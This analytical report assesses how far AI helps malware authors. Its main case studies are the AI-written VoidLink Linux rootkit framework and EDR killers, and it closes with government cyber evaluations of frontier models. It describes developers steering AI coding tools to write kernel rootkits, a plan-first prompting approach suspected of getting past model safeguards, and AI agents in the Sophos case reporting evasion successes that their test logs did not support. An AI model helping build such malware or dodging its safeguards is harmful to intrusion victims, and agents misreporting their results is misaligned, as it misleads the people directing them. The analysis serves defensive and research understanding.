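The model raises the novice's chance of success from 1% to 5%, so 95 novices in 100 still fail. A novice whose real aim is to disable security software and demand a ransom would do much better to buy the same tool as the first attacker, which would work 40% of the time without any AI. The 1% baseline is the right one only for a novice who needs something that isn't for sale, or who has no money or criminal contacts.

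The skilled developer's success rate rises by only five points, but the time saved matters far more. Cutting each attempt from six months to one raises the number of attempts per year from two to twelve, and the expected number of working rootkits from 1.2 to 7.8, or 6.5 times as many. This assumes that the developer works all year and has a use for that many rootkits. A developer who needs only one gets it about five months sooner.

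Which of these gains matters most depends on the number of attackers of each kind and the damage each can do. There are probably far more buyers than rootkit developers, but a good rootkit used by a spy may do harm that no EDR killer could.

### When shared tools stop working

The strength of the existing market is a good reason to doubt that AI adds much for ordinary criminals, but defenders can study tools that many people use. ESET reports that one of the three outside tools in the Gentlemen's collection was in use by 23 January 2026, and that the security company Huntress described it publicly on 19 March, about eight weeks later. If a model can cheaply produce a fresh version whenever the old one stops working, it may help attackers a lot without doing anything new.

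Suppose defenders learn to recognise the buyer's tool, and its success rate falls from 40% to 15%. If the model can then write a variant that restores the 40% rate, its uplift is 25 points, but a test run before defenders recognised the tool would have measured only two.

Gangs behave as if having a variety of tools is valuable. Warlock has brought dozens of EDR killers to a single intrusion, which it wouldn't do if it could count on any one of them. ESET also sees the number of distinct EDR killers growing rapidly while the set of drivers they abuse stays fairly small. But criminals can already get variety without AI by paying for services that repackage a known tool so that security products no longer recognise it. A model provides uplift only if it is cheaper or better than those services.

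How much a new variant helps also depends on what the defenders blocked. A rewritten program may get past a block on the original program, but every variant that relies on a blocked driver should fail until the attacker switches to another driver. Driver blocking is less reliable in practice. ESET cites a case in which attackers had produced more than 2,500 versions of one flawed driver, all with valid signatures, and another in which they abused a driver whose certificate had expired and been revoked. It adds that blocking a driver stops an attack only at the last moment, when the affiliate already has high privileges and can try the next tool.

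A custom rootkit has no such shared component for defenders to block. A detection written for Reptile's files may not match a new rootkit, although products that watch for suspicious behaviour may still catch it. So there is a stronger case that making custom code easier to write helps attackers with rootkits on Linux machines that load unsigned modules than with EDR killers on Windows, where a new program may still depend on an old driver.

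## VoidLink, a rootkit framework written largely by AI

VoidLink is a collection of Linux malware, including several kernel rootkits, that someone built with an AI coding tool in late 2025. It is the best-documented case of AI writing kernel malware, because the plans and source code leaked from a server that anyone could browse. The companies that analysed it agree that AI helped write it but disagree about how much the person directing the AI knew about kernel programming. That person's knowledge determines whether AI mainly saved them time or gave them an ability they lacked.

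### What VoidLink does

A researcher at the security company Check Point found VoidLink in December 2025 on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. The researcher told the podcast Cybersecurity Today that a search for rootkit components was turning up a few files a day, mostly published malware that someone had compiled and uploaded. VoidLink stood out because it was new, well engineered and unusually rich in features, and because its developer had used Zig, an uncommon programming language.

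Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) describes a complete system for running intrusions. An implant on each victim's machine receives commands from a server, which the attacker controls through a web dashboard in Chinese. The attacker can extend the implant with 37 plugins, most of which gather information, steal passwords and keys, spread to other machines or erase traces. The implant recognises five large cloud providers and detects whether it is running in a container, an isolated environment that cloud services often use to run programs.

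The rootkits hide the implant's processes, files and network connections, as well as themselves. VoidLink uses a user-mode rootkit on old kernels, and a kernel module, eBPF programs or both on newer ones. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, a study of the kernel components, reports that the attacker can send commands to the rootkit over the network to hide more things, give a program root privileges or destroy the evidence.

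Elastic recommends enforced module signing, Secure Boot and lockdown mode as defences. Check Point says eBPF programs can do some of the hiding on newer systems that refuse ordinary modules, but lockdown mode restricts eBPF too. VoidLink therefore fits the expectation that AI-built kernel malware would appear first on Linux machines with weak rules for loading kernel code.

The researcher who found VoidLink said it contained no new technique. Sysdig agrees that the individual techniques are well documented, but it had not seen server-built kernel modules in any earlier malware. Elastic calls the combination of a kernel module and eBPF rare. VoidLink looks like the work of a good professional team, as Check Point first described it, and doesn't go far beyond what such teams already build.

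### What each team had to work with

The analysts disagree partly because they examined different material. For its first report, on 13 January 2026, Check Point relied on program files and the attacker's dashboard, and credited several developers with expert knowledge of many programming languages and of operating system internals. A week later, after the leak, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of the framework, probably under the direction of one person. The same research team had mistaken AI's work for the work of several experts, so the quality of the finished program is weak evidence of its author's skill.

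*New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns* (Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026), a Cisco Talos report, is based on evidence from actual intrusions, while Elastic had a dump of the rootkits' source code and build history.

| Team | Published in 2026 | Material | View of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | 13 and 20 January | Program files, then leaked plans, instructions and source code | At first several experts, then one capable person directing AI |
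| Sysdig | 16 January | Five program files, one with rootkit source code inside | A skilled developer who used AI to work faster |
| Cisco Talos | 10 February | Intrusions and victims | Knows Chinese; may or may not be one of the attackers |
| Elastic Security Labs | March | Rootkit source code, compiled modules and scripts | Moderate Linux knowledge would be enough |

Downing's *VoidLink*, a smaller fifth analysis written for the security company Ontinue, examined a single program file and concluded that AI had generated it with little human review. The file's digital fingerprint shows that it was one of Sysdig's five, the one containing the source code. Sysdig had taken the same file as partial evidence of a skilled developer.

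### From a plan to working malware in a week

The developer used TRAE SOLO, the paid AI assistant in TRAE, a programming tool made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. TRAE automatically saves files containing parts of a user's instructions to the model. The developer seems to have copied these files to a server along with the source code and left the folder open to the internet.

The files show that the developer used "spec-driven development", agreeing a detailed written specification with the model before letting it write code. The developer began with a small existing codebase and a document about the control server's design, and first asked the model for a summary of the architecture and a technical roadmap. Check Point suspects that asking for a plan before any code may also have been a way around the model's safeguards.

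The model then produced a plan for three imaginary teams, each working in its own programming language. It included schedules, task lists, coding standards and tests that each feature had to pass. The earliest of these documents is dated 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December describes a working implant and more than 88,000 lines of code, and by then someone had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal. The researcher who found it said the developer could have submitted it, since malware authors often use the site to see which security products detect their work.

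A model almost certainly wrote most of VoidLink's code. Check Point found that the source code followed the AI-written coding standards almost exactly. It also grew to 88,000 lines in seven days, or about 12,500 lines a day, far more than one person could write by hand.

Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80% four days before Check Point revealed the leak. It based this on very uniform debugging messages, identical version labels on every component, and the placeholder name "John Doe". Sysdig doesn't explain how it arrived at the number, and its evidence was much weaker than the leaked files. But it reached its view without those files, whereas Elastic and Downing found their signs of AI after Check Point had published its findings.

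It is less certain that only one person was involved. In January, Check Point called a single developer likely, but by March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) stated this as fact. The three teams in the plan were fictional, but two or three people sharing the tool could have left similar files.

### Thirty weeks of work in one?

The most quoted claim about VoidLink, that AI did 30 weeks of work in one, takes its 30-week figure from the AI-generated schedule. Nobody measured how long people would have needed. In January, Check Point wrote only that the documents presented the project as a 30-week effort. Its March digest went further and described what "normally would have been" a 30-week effort by three teams.

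Even the schedule is inconsistent, as the earliest plan runs for 20 weeks and the documents as a whole cover more than 30. The developer hadn't finished everything in the plan by 4 December. In its first report, Check Point describes the feature for relaying messages between infected machines as not fully implemented. One plugin was meant to gain higher privileges through a known Linux flaw, but the developer had compiled it for a Mac, and Check Point says it wouldn't have worked.

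Cisco Talos puts the development time at around two months and says a small team would have struggled to match this without an AI coding tool. This is an expert's opinion about a hypothetical team, but it is more plausible than the 30-week claim.

The apparent speed-up depends heavily on the numbers used. It is a factor of 30 if 30 weeks is divided by one week, but about 2.3 if the original 20 weeks is divided by two months. Both calculations start from a number that a model made up, so the true factor could lie outside this range.

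It is also unclear when the work began. Talos found victims dating back to September 2025, more than two months before the earliest plan. It assesses that these victims were infected with version 1.0, whereas the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If so, at least one working version existed before that plan was written, and the model may have been rebuilding a system whose design the developer had already tested.

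Check Point describes the starting codebase as minimal and thinks the model rewrote all of it. Both accounts could be right if version 1.0 was small, or if the developer gave the model only part of it. Version labels don't resolve the question, because the program Check Point found on VirusTotal carried a version 3 label. Still, a complete rewrite is much easier for someone who already knows what works.

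AI may still have saved a lot of time. Producing that much working code in a week is remarkable, even with an earlier version to draw on. But how long this developer would have taken without AI is unknown.

### Running the workflow again

Check Point tested its account by repeating the process. It used the ordinary edition of TRAE because the leaked documents made the planning step unnecessary. It gave a model the specifications and had it build the framework in sprints, short blocks of work each with its own goals and tests. The model gradually produced code that resembled the original in structure and content.

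This is good evidence that a model could have written the original code from those documents. It is much weaker evidence about what a novice could do, because the specifications already described what to build, how the parts should fit together and how to check each one. The testers were also professionals, and the researcher who found VoidLink used to write malware for authorised security tests.

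Check Point writes that the developer still has to test the code, integrate the parts and refine the specifications. For most software, a novice could do a fair amount of that by running the program and seeing whether it works, but testing a kernel rootkit takes more preparation. Check Point shows the source files from after the second sprint but doesn't report whether the rerun produced a working rootkit.

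Anyone who downloaded the specifications from the open server could also try the same thing, and would then benefit from both the model and the leaked specifications. A fair estimate of the model's uplift for that person would compare having both with having the specifications alone.

### How much of VoidLink is kernel code

The 88,000-line figure covers the whole framework, including the control server and the plugins. Elastic describes three stand-alone kernel modules of 1,148, 767 and 876 lines, which total 2,791 lines, or about 3% of the framework. They do much the same job on different kernels, so a victim's machine would run only one of them.

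The comparison is rough because Elastic's files may not be the ones Check Point counted, and Elastic also found more polished versions of the modules and a set of eBPF programs. But even if the kernel code were five times as long as those three files, it would be only about 16% of the framework. Most of the 88,000 lines therefore show how quickly AI can write ordinary software for an attacker.

The build history is more informative about kernel programming. Elastic identified at least four generations of the rootkit. The first was for CentOS 7, an old version of Linux for servers. The second had to work differently because newer kernels had closed off the interfaces and weaknesses the first relied on. The third was ready for regular use, and the attacker could choose its settings when loading it. A later variant, labeled "Ultimate Stealth v5" in its comments, added more protection against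 inspection and could stop an administrator from shutting down chosen programs.

The component for hiding network connections took ten attempts. Linux has two common tools for listing connections, and they get their information from the kernel in different ways, so hiding a connection from one doesn't hide it from the other. The developer had a reliable solution for the first tool, but the early versions for the second were unreliable, and one approach made the kernel unstable. The developer eventually used an eBPF program for the second tool. There were also six versions of a program for hiding processes, but the production rootkit used the kernel module for that instead.

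Several of these files contain notes that propose one approach after another, which Elastic interprets as a model's reasoning left in the code. The dump also contains modules compiled for particular kernels, so somebody had built the code for real systems. Elastic thinks the developer set the requirements and tested each version, while the model wrote the code and fixed the errors found in testing.

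If that is right, the model couldn't reliably write this kind of code on the first try, but it could produce working code with feedback. Some of that feedback would have taken little skill to give, such as reporting that a connection was still visible or that the machine had crashed. Explaining why it crashed is much harder, and the files don't show whether the person or the model did that.

None of the analyses reports how long VoidLink went unnoticed on a well-defended machine. Sysdig and Elastic both describe ways to detect it, mostly by watching for its behaviour or comparing different views of the same machine. Both companies sell security products, so they have a reason to say it can be detected, but they explain their methods in enough detail for others to check.

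### Victims, attackers and the missing model

In its first report, Check Point said it had found no evidence of real infections. Talos later found victims from September 2025 to January 2026, mostly technology companies and some in financial services. It attributes the intrusions to a group it calls UAT-9921. Talos believes, with medium confidence, that the group has been active since at least 2019. The group got in with stolen passwords or by exploiting known types of flaw in server software. It doesn't seem to have used AI during the intrusions themselves.

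The group had the source code of VoidLink's kernel modules and tools for controlling implants without the server. This suggests a close connection to the developer, though Talos couldn't tell whether they were the same people. *UAT-9921*, an entry in the malware database Malpedia, calls the group "China-nexus", but Talos says only that the group knows Chinese.

Talos also couldn't rule out that the intrusions were red-team exercises, in which a company hires people to attack it to test its defences. VoidLink records every action its users take and gives them different levels of access, including one for people who only watch. Criminals have little use for such features, but a security firm that answers to clients and lawyers might need them. If VoidLink came from such a firm, it would still show that AI can help produce kernel malware, but its developer would more likely be experienced, and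 the evidence of actual harm would be much weaker.

The victims Talos reports are better evidence that someone used VoidLink against real targets than the two internet addresses Elastic cites from the attacker's scripts. Sysdig and Downing identify one of those addresses as VoidLink's control server, and a developer testing the rootkit on their own server would leave the same trace. Talos still calls VoidLink a "near-production-ready proof of concept", while Downing says it is "not a proof of concept" because it is deployable and has working infrastructure.

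The published analyses don't identify the model, which matters because a result from an old or freely available model would be weak evidence of how much the latest ones help attackers. TRAE offers models from several companies. It had stopped offering Claude by 5 November, about three weeks before the earliest VoidLink plan, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025). *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) reports that the core models left in TRAE's international edition included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

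The developer may have used a different model. Readers of the newsletter ChinaTalk later observed that the Chinese and international editions offered different models, and that users could connect an outside coding service with their own key. We can conclude only that a model available in late 2025 was good enough. We can't tell from VoidLink how much more, if at all, newer models such as Astra would help rootkit authors.

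### Did the developer know how to write a rootkit?

Sysdig and Elastic studied some of the same kernel code. Both quote the same Chinese-language comment, which explains that an eBPF program handles one kind of hiding because it is more stable. They reach very different conclusions about the person behind the code.

Sysdig argues that the code comments are precise, in natural Chinese, and show real knowledge of kernel development, including a change in Linux 5.7 that broke older rootkits. It takes the choice of Zig and the several fallback methods for controlling the rootkit as signs of practical experience. Sysdig believes a skilled developer supplied the architecture and security expertise, and used AI for routine parts such as debugging messages and templates.

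Elastic also considers the rootkit technically sophisticated and accepts that a person tested it, but thinks the model wrote the comments. Many of them explain things any kernel programmer would know, such as that a three-line decryption loop decrypts. One file lists its changes in five numbered phases, from fixing security faults to adding defences, which looks like a series of requests to a chatbot. Elastic concludes that people with "moderate Linux knowledge" can now produce kernel rootkits, which used to take years of specialist experience.

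Sysdig's argument is weaker than it was before the leak. Language models write fluent Chinese, and the leaked plans are in Chinese. The change in Linux 5.7 is public, and Elastic traces VoidLink's way of handling it to published rootkits that a model could have learned from. The leak also showed that the model had drafted the architecture and plans as well as the routine code, although the model started from the developer's own document.

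Elastic's conclusion doesn't follow from the comments either. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but an expert who asked a model for the same code would get the same comments. Elastic shows that the developer didn't need to write kernel code by hand, but not that someone unable to write it could have directed the work.

The mistakes in VoidLink are similarly ambiguous. Downing found that the implant's start-up steps skip phase 7 and use phase 5 twice, and that the developer had left detailed debugging messages in the program. Sysdig noticed that the numbers for two commands are swapped between two ways of controlling the rootkit. These are signs that nobody read the code closely. But Check Point thought many of the files were unfinished builds, where debugging messages are normal. A busy expert might also not read every line. Leaving the server open was careless,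 but it doesn't show that the developer lacked kernel expertise.

Check Point's March digest credits the developer with "deep security knowledge". This seems likely, since the developer had a design for the control server, some existing code, working infrastructure and a clear idea of what attackers need. But people can know how to run an intrusion without knowing how to program a kernel, so the developer could have been an experienced attacker who had never written a kernel module. In that case, Sysdig would be right that VoidLink needed a skilled person, and Elastic would also be right that AI replaced a skill that used to take years to learn.

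That seems at least as plausible as either company's own account, but the evidence for it is thin. If so, the first to benefit would be attackers who already have most of the other skills they need. Complete beginners would still not know how to specify the tool, test it, or use it without exposing their files on an open server.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

The developer's full conversations with the model would be the best evidence, but Check Point doesn't have them. The exchanges about the ten attempts to hide network connections would be useful to check. If the developer mostly reported that the last version had crashed and asked for another, Elastic would have a strong case. If the developer explained what was going wrong inside the kernel and told the model how to fix it, Sysdig's account would be much more likely.

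The source code of version 1.0 could also help. If it included a working kernel module that the same person had written without AI, they already had the skill, and AI later mainly saved them time. If version 1.0 had no kernel module, or if AI had written that one too, the question would remain open. Knowing who wrote the design document and the starting code would also help, since the developer could have taken them from someone else.

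Even a complete history would describe only one developer. Testing Elastic's broader claim would require an uplift study of people with moderate Linux knowledge who use the same kind of tool but don't have the leaked specifications. The study would also have to count failed attempts, which cases like VoidLink leave out because attackers have no reason to upload a module that just crashes machines to VirusTotal.

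## How other AI-written malware has performed

VoidLink is the work of an unusually capable developer. Most of the AI-written malware that security companies have collected is much weaker, and hardly any of it is known to touch the kernel. One sample with "rootkit" in its name contains no working rootkit. These collections don't represent attackers' use of AI well, though, because analysts can't reliably recognise AI-written code, and the code they do recognise tends to come from careless authors.

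### Unit 42's 405 samples

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to find out how much AI malware had reached the company's customers. The team started with 405 files from VirusTotal, published research and Palo Alto's own file-scanning service. It searched records from customers' computers for each file and found 12 of them, or about 3%.

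Unit 42 used a very broad criterion for including files. AI could be part of how the malware worked, how the attacker delivered it, or only how it was branded. The collection ranges from ransomware that uses a language model to cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename, so a file could count as AI-linked even if a person wrote every line of it. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 files had a kernel component.

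The files that never turned up on a customer's computer were demonstrations, samples that companies had submitted to test their own defences, and ordinary malware posing as an AI product. Some of the demonstration ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security company ESET initially mistook PromptLock for a real threat, though the university's own researchers had built the ransomware as a proof of concept.

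The 12 files that turned up belong to five malware families, and Unit 42 doesn't describe a kernel component in any of them. Most are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware strain that several researchers believe a model partly wrote. (The text counts seven, but the file list has eight.) FunkSec turned off Microsoft's antivirus using Windows's own settings and scripting tools. Its developer built seven versions in six days, which Unit 42 considers a sign of AI assistance. The most widespread of the 12 files was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. Another is in the collection only because attackers delivered it with AI-themed bait.

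### Why 3% isn't a success rate

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, cited the 12 of 405 AI-linked files that reached customers as evidence that AI doesn't make malware more successful. That conclusion requires the same figure for human-written malware, which Unit 42 doesn't give. About 3% of the AI-linked files reached customers, which would be three times the rate for human-written files collected in the same way if that rate were 1%, but much lower than it if it were 10%.

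The figure for human-written malware could easily be low too. Most of the rootkit files that VoidLink's discoverer saw on VirusTotal were copies of published malware, and demonstrations and test uploads were common long before language models.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't measure uplift, because AI may change who writes malware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skilled authors produce 100 pieces of malware a year and 10 reach a victim. With AI's help, they produce 200, of which 24 reach a victim, and newcomers produce another 800, of which 8 do. The overall success rate falls from 10% to 3.2%, even though the skilled authors' rate rises to 12% and the number of pieces reaching a victim rises from 10 to 32.

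The search could also have missed real attacks. The records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before Unit 42 published the analysis and about three months before VoidLink's earliest known victims. Unit 42 doesn't date most of the samples, and any created after June 2025 would count as never having reached a customer, even if they later did.

Unit 42 also searched by hash, which matches only one exact file. An attacker who rebuilds the malware for each victim, as VoidLink's server does with its kernel modules, produces a new hash every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* describes a simpler example, an AI-written script that the security company Huntress recovered in June 2026 after an intruder had used it to map a victim's network. Huntress thought the script was unlikely to appear again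 in the same form, so a search based on files from public collections would probably never find it.

Unit 42's data show that up to mid-2025, Palo Alto's customers had encountered few of these particular files, and that Palo Alto's products blocked the ones they encountered. This is narrower than Unit 42's conclusion that malware authors haven't yet managed to use AI to get malware onto well-defended machines, but it is still some evidence against the idea that AI had produced a lot of successful malware by then.

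### Arctic Wolf's collection and deepseek_rootkit

Arctic Wolf, another security company, assembled a much larger collection of 22,331 files from malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026. It selected them with YARA, a tool that searches files for chosen patterns. Some patterns were traces that models leave in code, such as tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emoji and references to web pages. Others were signs that a program contacts a language model while running, which about 8% of the files seemed to do.

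These rules make the collection closer to a study of AI-written malware than Unit 42's, but they also limit it to malware with recognisable traces. DeepSeek's prominence in the collection may partly reflect this limit. More than half of the samples that Arctic Wolf chose for manual review had filenames beginning with "deepseek_", and DeepSeek's web-search mode leaves distinctive citation marks in its output. DeepSeek may really have been popular with malware authors, since it was cheap and worked well in Chinese, but a model whose output carried no such traces would look less popular than it was.

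The deepseek_rootkit sample is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It searches the internet for poorly secured database servers, guesses passwords for remote logins, and mines cryptocurrency on the machines it infects. Arctic Wolf thinks DeepSeek probably generated it, partly because the name appears throughout its logs and installation paths. The worm can spread, but bugs keep its rootkit functions from working.

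This is roughly what one would expect if AI helped most with ordinary programming. Scanning for servers and guessing passwords are routine tasks with many published examples, whereas hiding from the rest of the system is much harder. VoidLink's developer made ten attempts to hide network connections, and deepseek_rootkit's developer may have stopped too early. One failed sample therefore can't show that the model couldn't write a rootkit, and a newer model might have fixed the bugs.

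Some of the other samples didn't run at all. Several tried to load a well-known Windows password-stealing program as if it were a Python library, so they crashed immediately. Arctic Wolf interprets such failures as signs of people learning by trial and error. That may be right, but most of the files are snapshots, so a broken file doesn't show whether its author got a later version to work.

NyxStealer, a password-stealing program that criminals sell as a service, is a better example of gradual improvement. It went through six generations, and its code shows signs of both AI and deliberate human refinement. Arctic Wolf calls it one of the most mature commercial families among the 92 samples it studied in depth. Like VoidLink, NyxStealer suggests that AI-written malware works best when a knowledgeable person keeps correcting it.

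When Arctic Wolf collected the 22,331 files, signature-based antivirus products detected no threat in 39% of them. Arctic Wolf sees this as evidence of evasion or new code. However, some of these files may have gone undetected because they were broken or harmless, and antivirus makers have little reason to write a signature for a program that can't run. When Arctic Wolf tested a selection of samples in its laboratory, its endpoint product blocked most of them before they could start.

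Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files (roughly 310) to known espionage or criminal groups. It attributes the rest to "unknown or lower-skill actors", which would include any skilled authors who hid their identity.

### The Warlock gang's EDR killer

Apart from VoidLink, the case closest to the kernel is an EDR killer that the ransomware gang Warlock used. ESET strongly suspects that AI helped write it. The program prints a list of "possible fixes" when something goes wrong, as code from a chatbot often does. It also tries several unrelated vulnerable drivers until one works.

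The list of fixes seems the better clue. Warlock was already trying one EDR killer after another, so someone in the gang could easily have thought of building the same approach into one program.

Even if AI wrote the whole tool, that wouldn't show that AI can write kernel malware, because a legitimate driver does the privileged work. Warlock's record with other drivers also doesn't suggest that it depended on AI to attack them. The most likely benefit was time saved on the ordinary part of the program. It is unknown how much time was saved, or whether this tool worked better than the others Warlock brought.

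### Few cases in the kernel

There are few publicly documented cases of AI-written kernel malware, and VoidLink is by far the clearest. Google's regular reports on how attackers use AI give plenty of examples, but most concern parts of an attack other than kernel malware.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first previously unknown flaw that Google believes a criminal group found and exploited with AI. Attackers who already had a valid password could use it to bypass two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool. The report also covers malware used against Ukrainian organisations, which hid its harmful code among large amounts of irrelevant code written by a model, and PROMPTSPY, an Android program that uses Google's Gemini model to choose where to tap on the victim's screen. None of these runs in the kernel. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's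 threat intelligence group, called malware comparable to PROMPTSPY "mostly experimental" in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*.

By September the examples had become more ambitious. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one attacker who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. In November Google reported that attackers were using AI agents to compare software before and after a security update, work out which flaw it fixed, and build an exploit. But Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Hultquist said attackers mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods, but were going after known, unfixed flaws much faster.

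The public record is consistent with at least three explanations for the shortage of kernel cases. Models may still struggle to write kernel code. Attackers may have little need for it, since stolen passwords and ready-made EDR killers already get many of them what they want. Or AI-written rootkits may exist, but nobody has found them or recognised AI's part in them.

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a case outside the kernel in which an attacker automated the tests that a rootkit author would also need. The attacker, who had links to ransomware attacks, set up virtual machines running Sophos and CrowdStrike security products, plus one with no EDR for comparison. Several AI agents, one of them using Claude Opus 4.5, helped build and test programs meant to deliver malware past these products. They produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques.

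The agents reported that most modules failed at first but almost all succeeded after repeated changes. Sophos found that the recorded test output didn't necessarily support this claim, and couldn't explain the discrepancy. An attacker who relied on the agents' summary might have used tools that didn't work in a real intrusion. Sophos also found that a person still reviewed the results and directed the work. AI clearly took over a lot of the labour, but it's much less certain that the tools it produced could reliably evade detection.

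### Recognising AI-written code

ESET's warning that no marker is conclusive applies especially when an attacker later edits or disguises the code. Many of the best clues are in source code, which analysts often don't have. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, explains in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* that compiling a program removes its comments. Log messages can survive, but obfuscation makes the code's origin even harder to judge. As far as she knows, she hasn't yet reverse engineered any entirely AI-written malware in her current job.

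| Clue | After compilation | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A model's reasoning left in comments | Disappears | Very few |
| Tidy comments on every function | Disappear | A careful programmer |
| Uniform, well-written log messages | Often remain | A professional codebase |
| Placeholder names | Can remain | Someone copied an example by hand |
| Many new versions in a few days | Remains visible if analysts find the versions | A skilled team or an automated build system |

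Clues that AI wrote a piece of malware are most useful in combination. Huntress, for instance, had the intruder's script in readable form. Its title ended with "FULLY FIXED", it contained a placeholder server name that the author had forgotten to replace, and it had five ways to find the same server. A person could have produced any one of these, but together they make a strong case that AI wrote the script. A compiled kernel module would preserve much less of this evidence.

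Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) states that AI's involvement is "often invisible in the finished artifact" and uses VoidLink as its example. That slightly overstates the case for VoidLink, since Sysdig suspected AI before the leak. But Sysdig had some of the source code, and a fully compiled and cleaned-up version would have given it much less evidence.

In its March digest, Check Point Research advises defenders to assume AI involvement by default, even when they see no sign of it. This may be sensible for planning defences, but it doesn't help measure uplift, because AI would get credit for malware that its developers could have written just as quickly by hand.

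### Careless authors, careful authors and vendors

The known cases of AI-written malware look worse than AI-written malware as a whole, because analysts recognise AI-written code more often when its author was careless. Suppose careless and careful authors each produce 100 pieces of malware with AI, and analysts recognise 50 of the careless authors' pieces as AI-written but only 5 of the careful authors'. Someone reading the public record could conclude that AI-written malware is usually shoddy, even though careful authors produced half of it.

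TuxBot, a program for taking over routers and other internet-connected devices, is an example of the AI-written malware that gets identified. *TuxBot v3 Evolution Shows Signs of LLM-Assisted IoT Botnet Development* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that its developer left the model's reasoning and safety disclaimer in the code. Several functions didn't work. Unit 42 believes that a manual review would have caught the errors, and that better versions may be in circulation. The same review would probably have removed the disclaimer and reasoning, making a better version harder to identify as AI-written.

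According to Check Point Research, the more capable attackers also leave far fewer traces on criminal forums, which mostly show people asking models for malware as if typing into a search engine. Several of the most informative cases came to light through the attackers' mistakes. VoidLink's developer left a server open, and the attacker in the Sophos case had a test machine registered under a Sophos customer's account, where it set off alerts.

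Other errors inflate the count. A broad definition can include malware that only uses an AI company's name, university demonstrations can be mistaken for attacks, and human-written code with tidy comments can match rules meant to find AI-written code. A collection can therefore overstate how much AI malware exists while also understating how good the best of it is.

Nearly all of this evidence also comes from security vendors, which gain from findings that alarm potential customers. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google says that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting its own AI defences. Vendors also gain from reassuring customers that their products work. Palo Alto reports that it blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, and Arctic Wolf follows its findings with a long account of how its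 products detect AI-written malware.

Neither incentive makes the findings false, but claims that don't help sales deserve somewhat more trust. Help Net Security quoted Google's third-quarter report as saying the company had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Huntress also wrote of its June case that AI "isn't changing the game", although it then recommended the kind of behavioural detection that security companies sell.

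AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, so they can connect an attacker to a model even if the finished program shows no sign of AI. Google knew that the Chinese-linked group APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on a tool for managing a network of relay devices, because the group made the requests through Google's own service. But each company sees only its own users, and none can see what an attacker does with a model running on the attacker's own computer.

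## Tests of models alone and of people using them

Analysts mostly don't know the skills, tools or failed attempts of the people behind the malware they collect. In a test, researchers choose the task and the model, and they can see the failures. Many tests now measure what models can do on their own, but most involve breaking into systems rather than building malware that has to stay there. Far fewer are uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model.

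### A simulated network with nobody defending it

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

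CTF challenges mostly test one skill at a time, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

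Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

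These results are relevant to how an attacker reaches a target and gains administrator rights. They provide much less evidence about kernel malware, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A rootkit is useful only when someone might notice the attacker, so a model could score well on these networks despite being very bad at hiding. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It plans simulations with monitoring, EDR and incident response, in which a model would benefit from hiding or disabling the security software.

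### How quickly test results go out of date

The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. It isn't clear whether the two models mark a new trend or a single jump.

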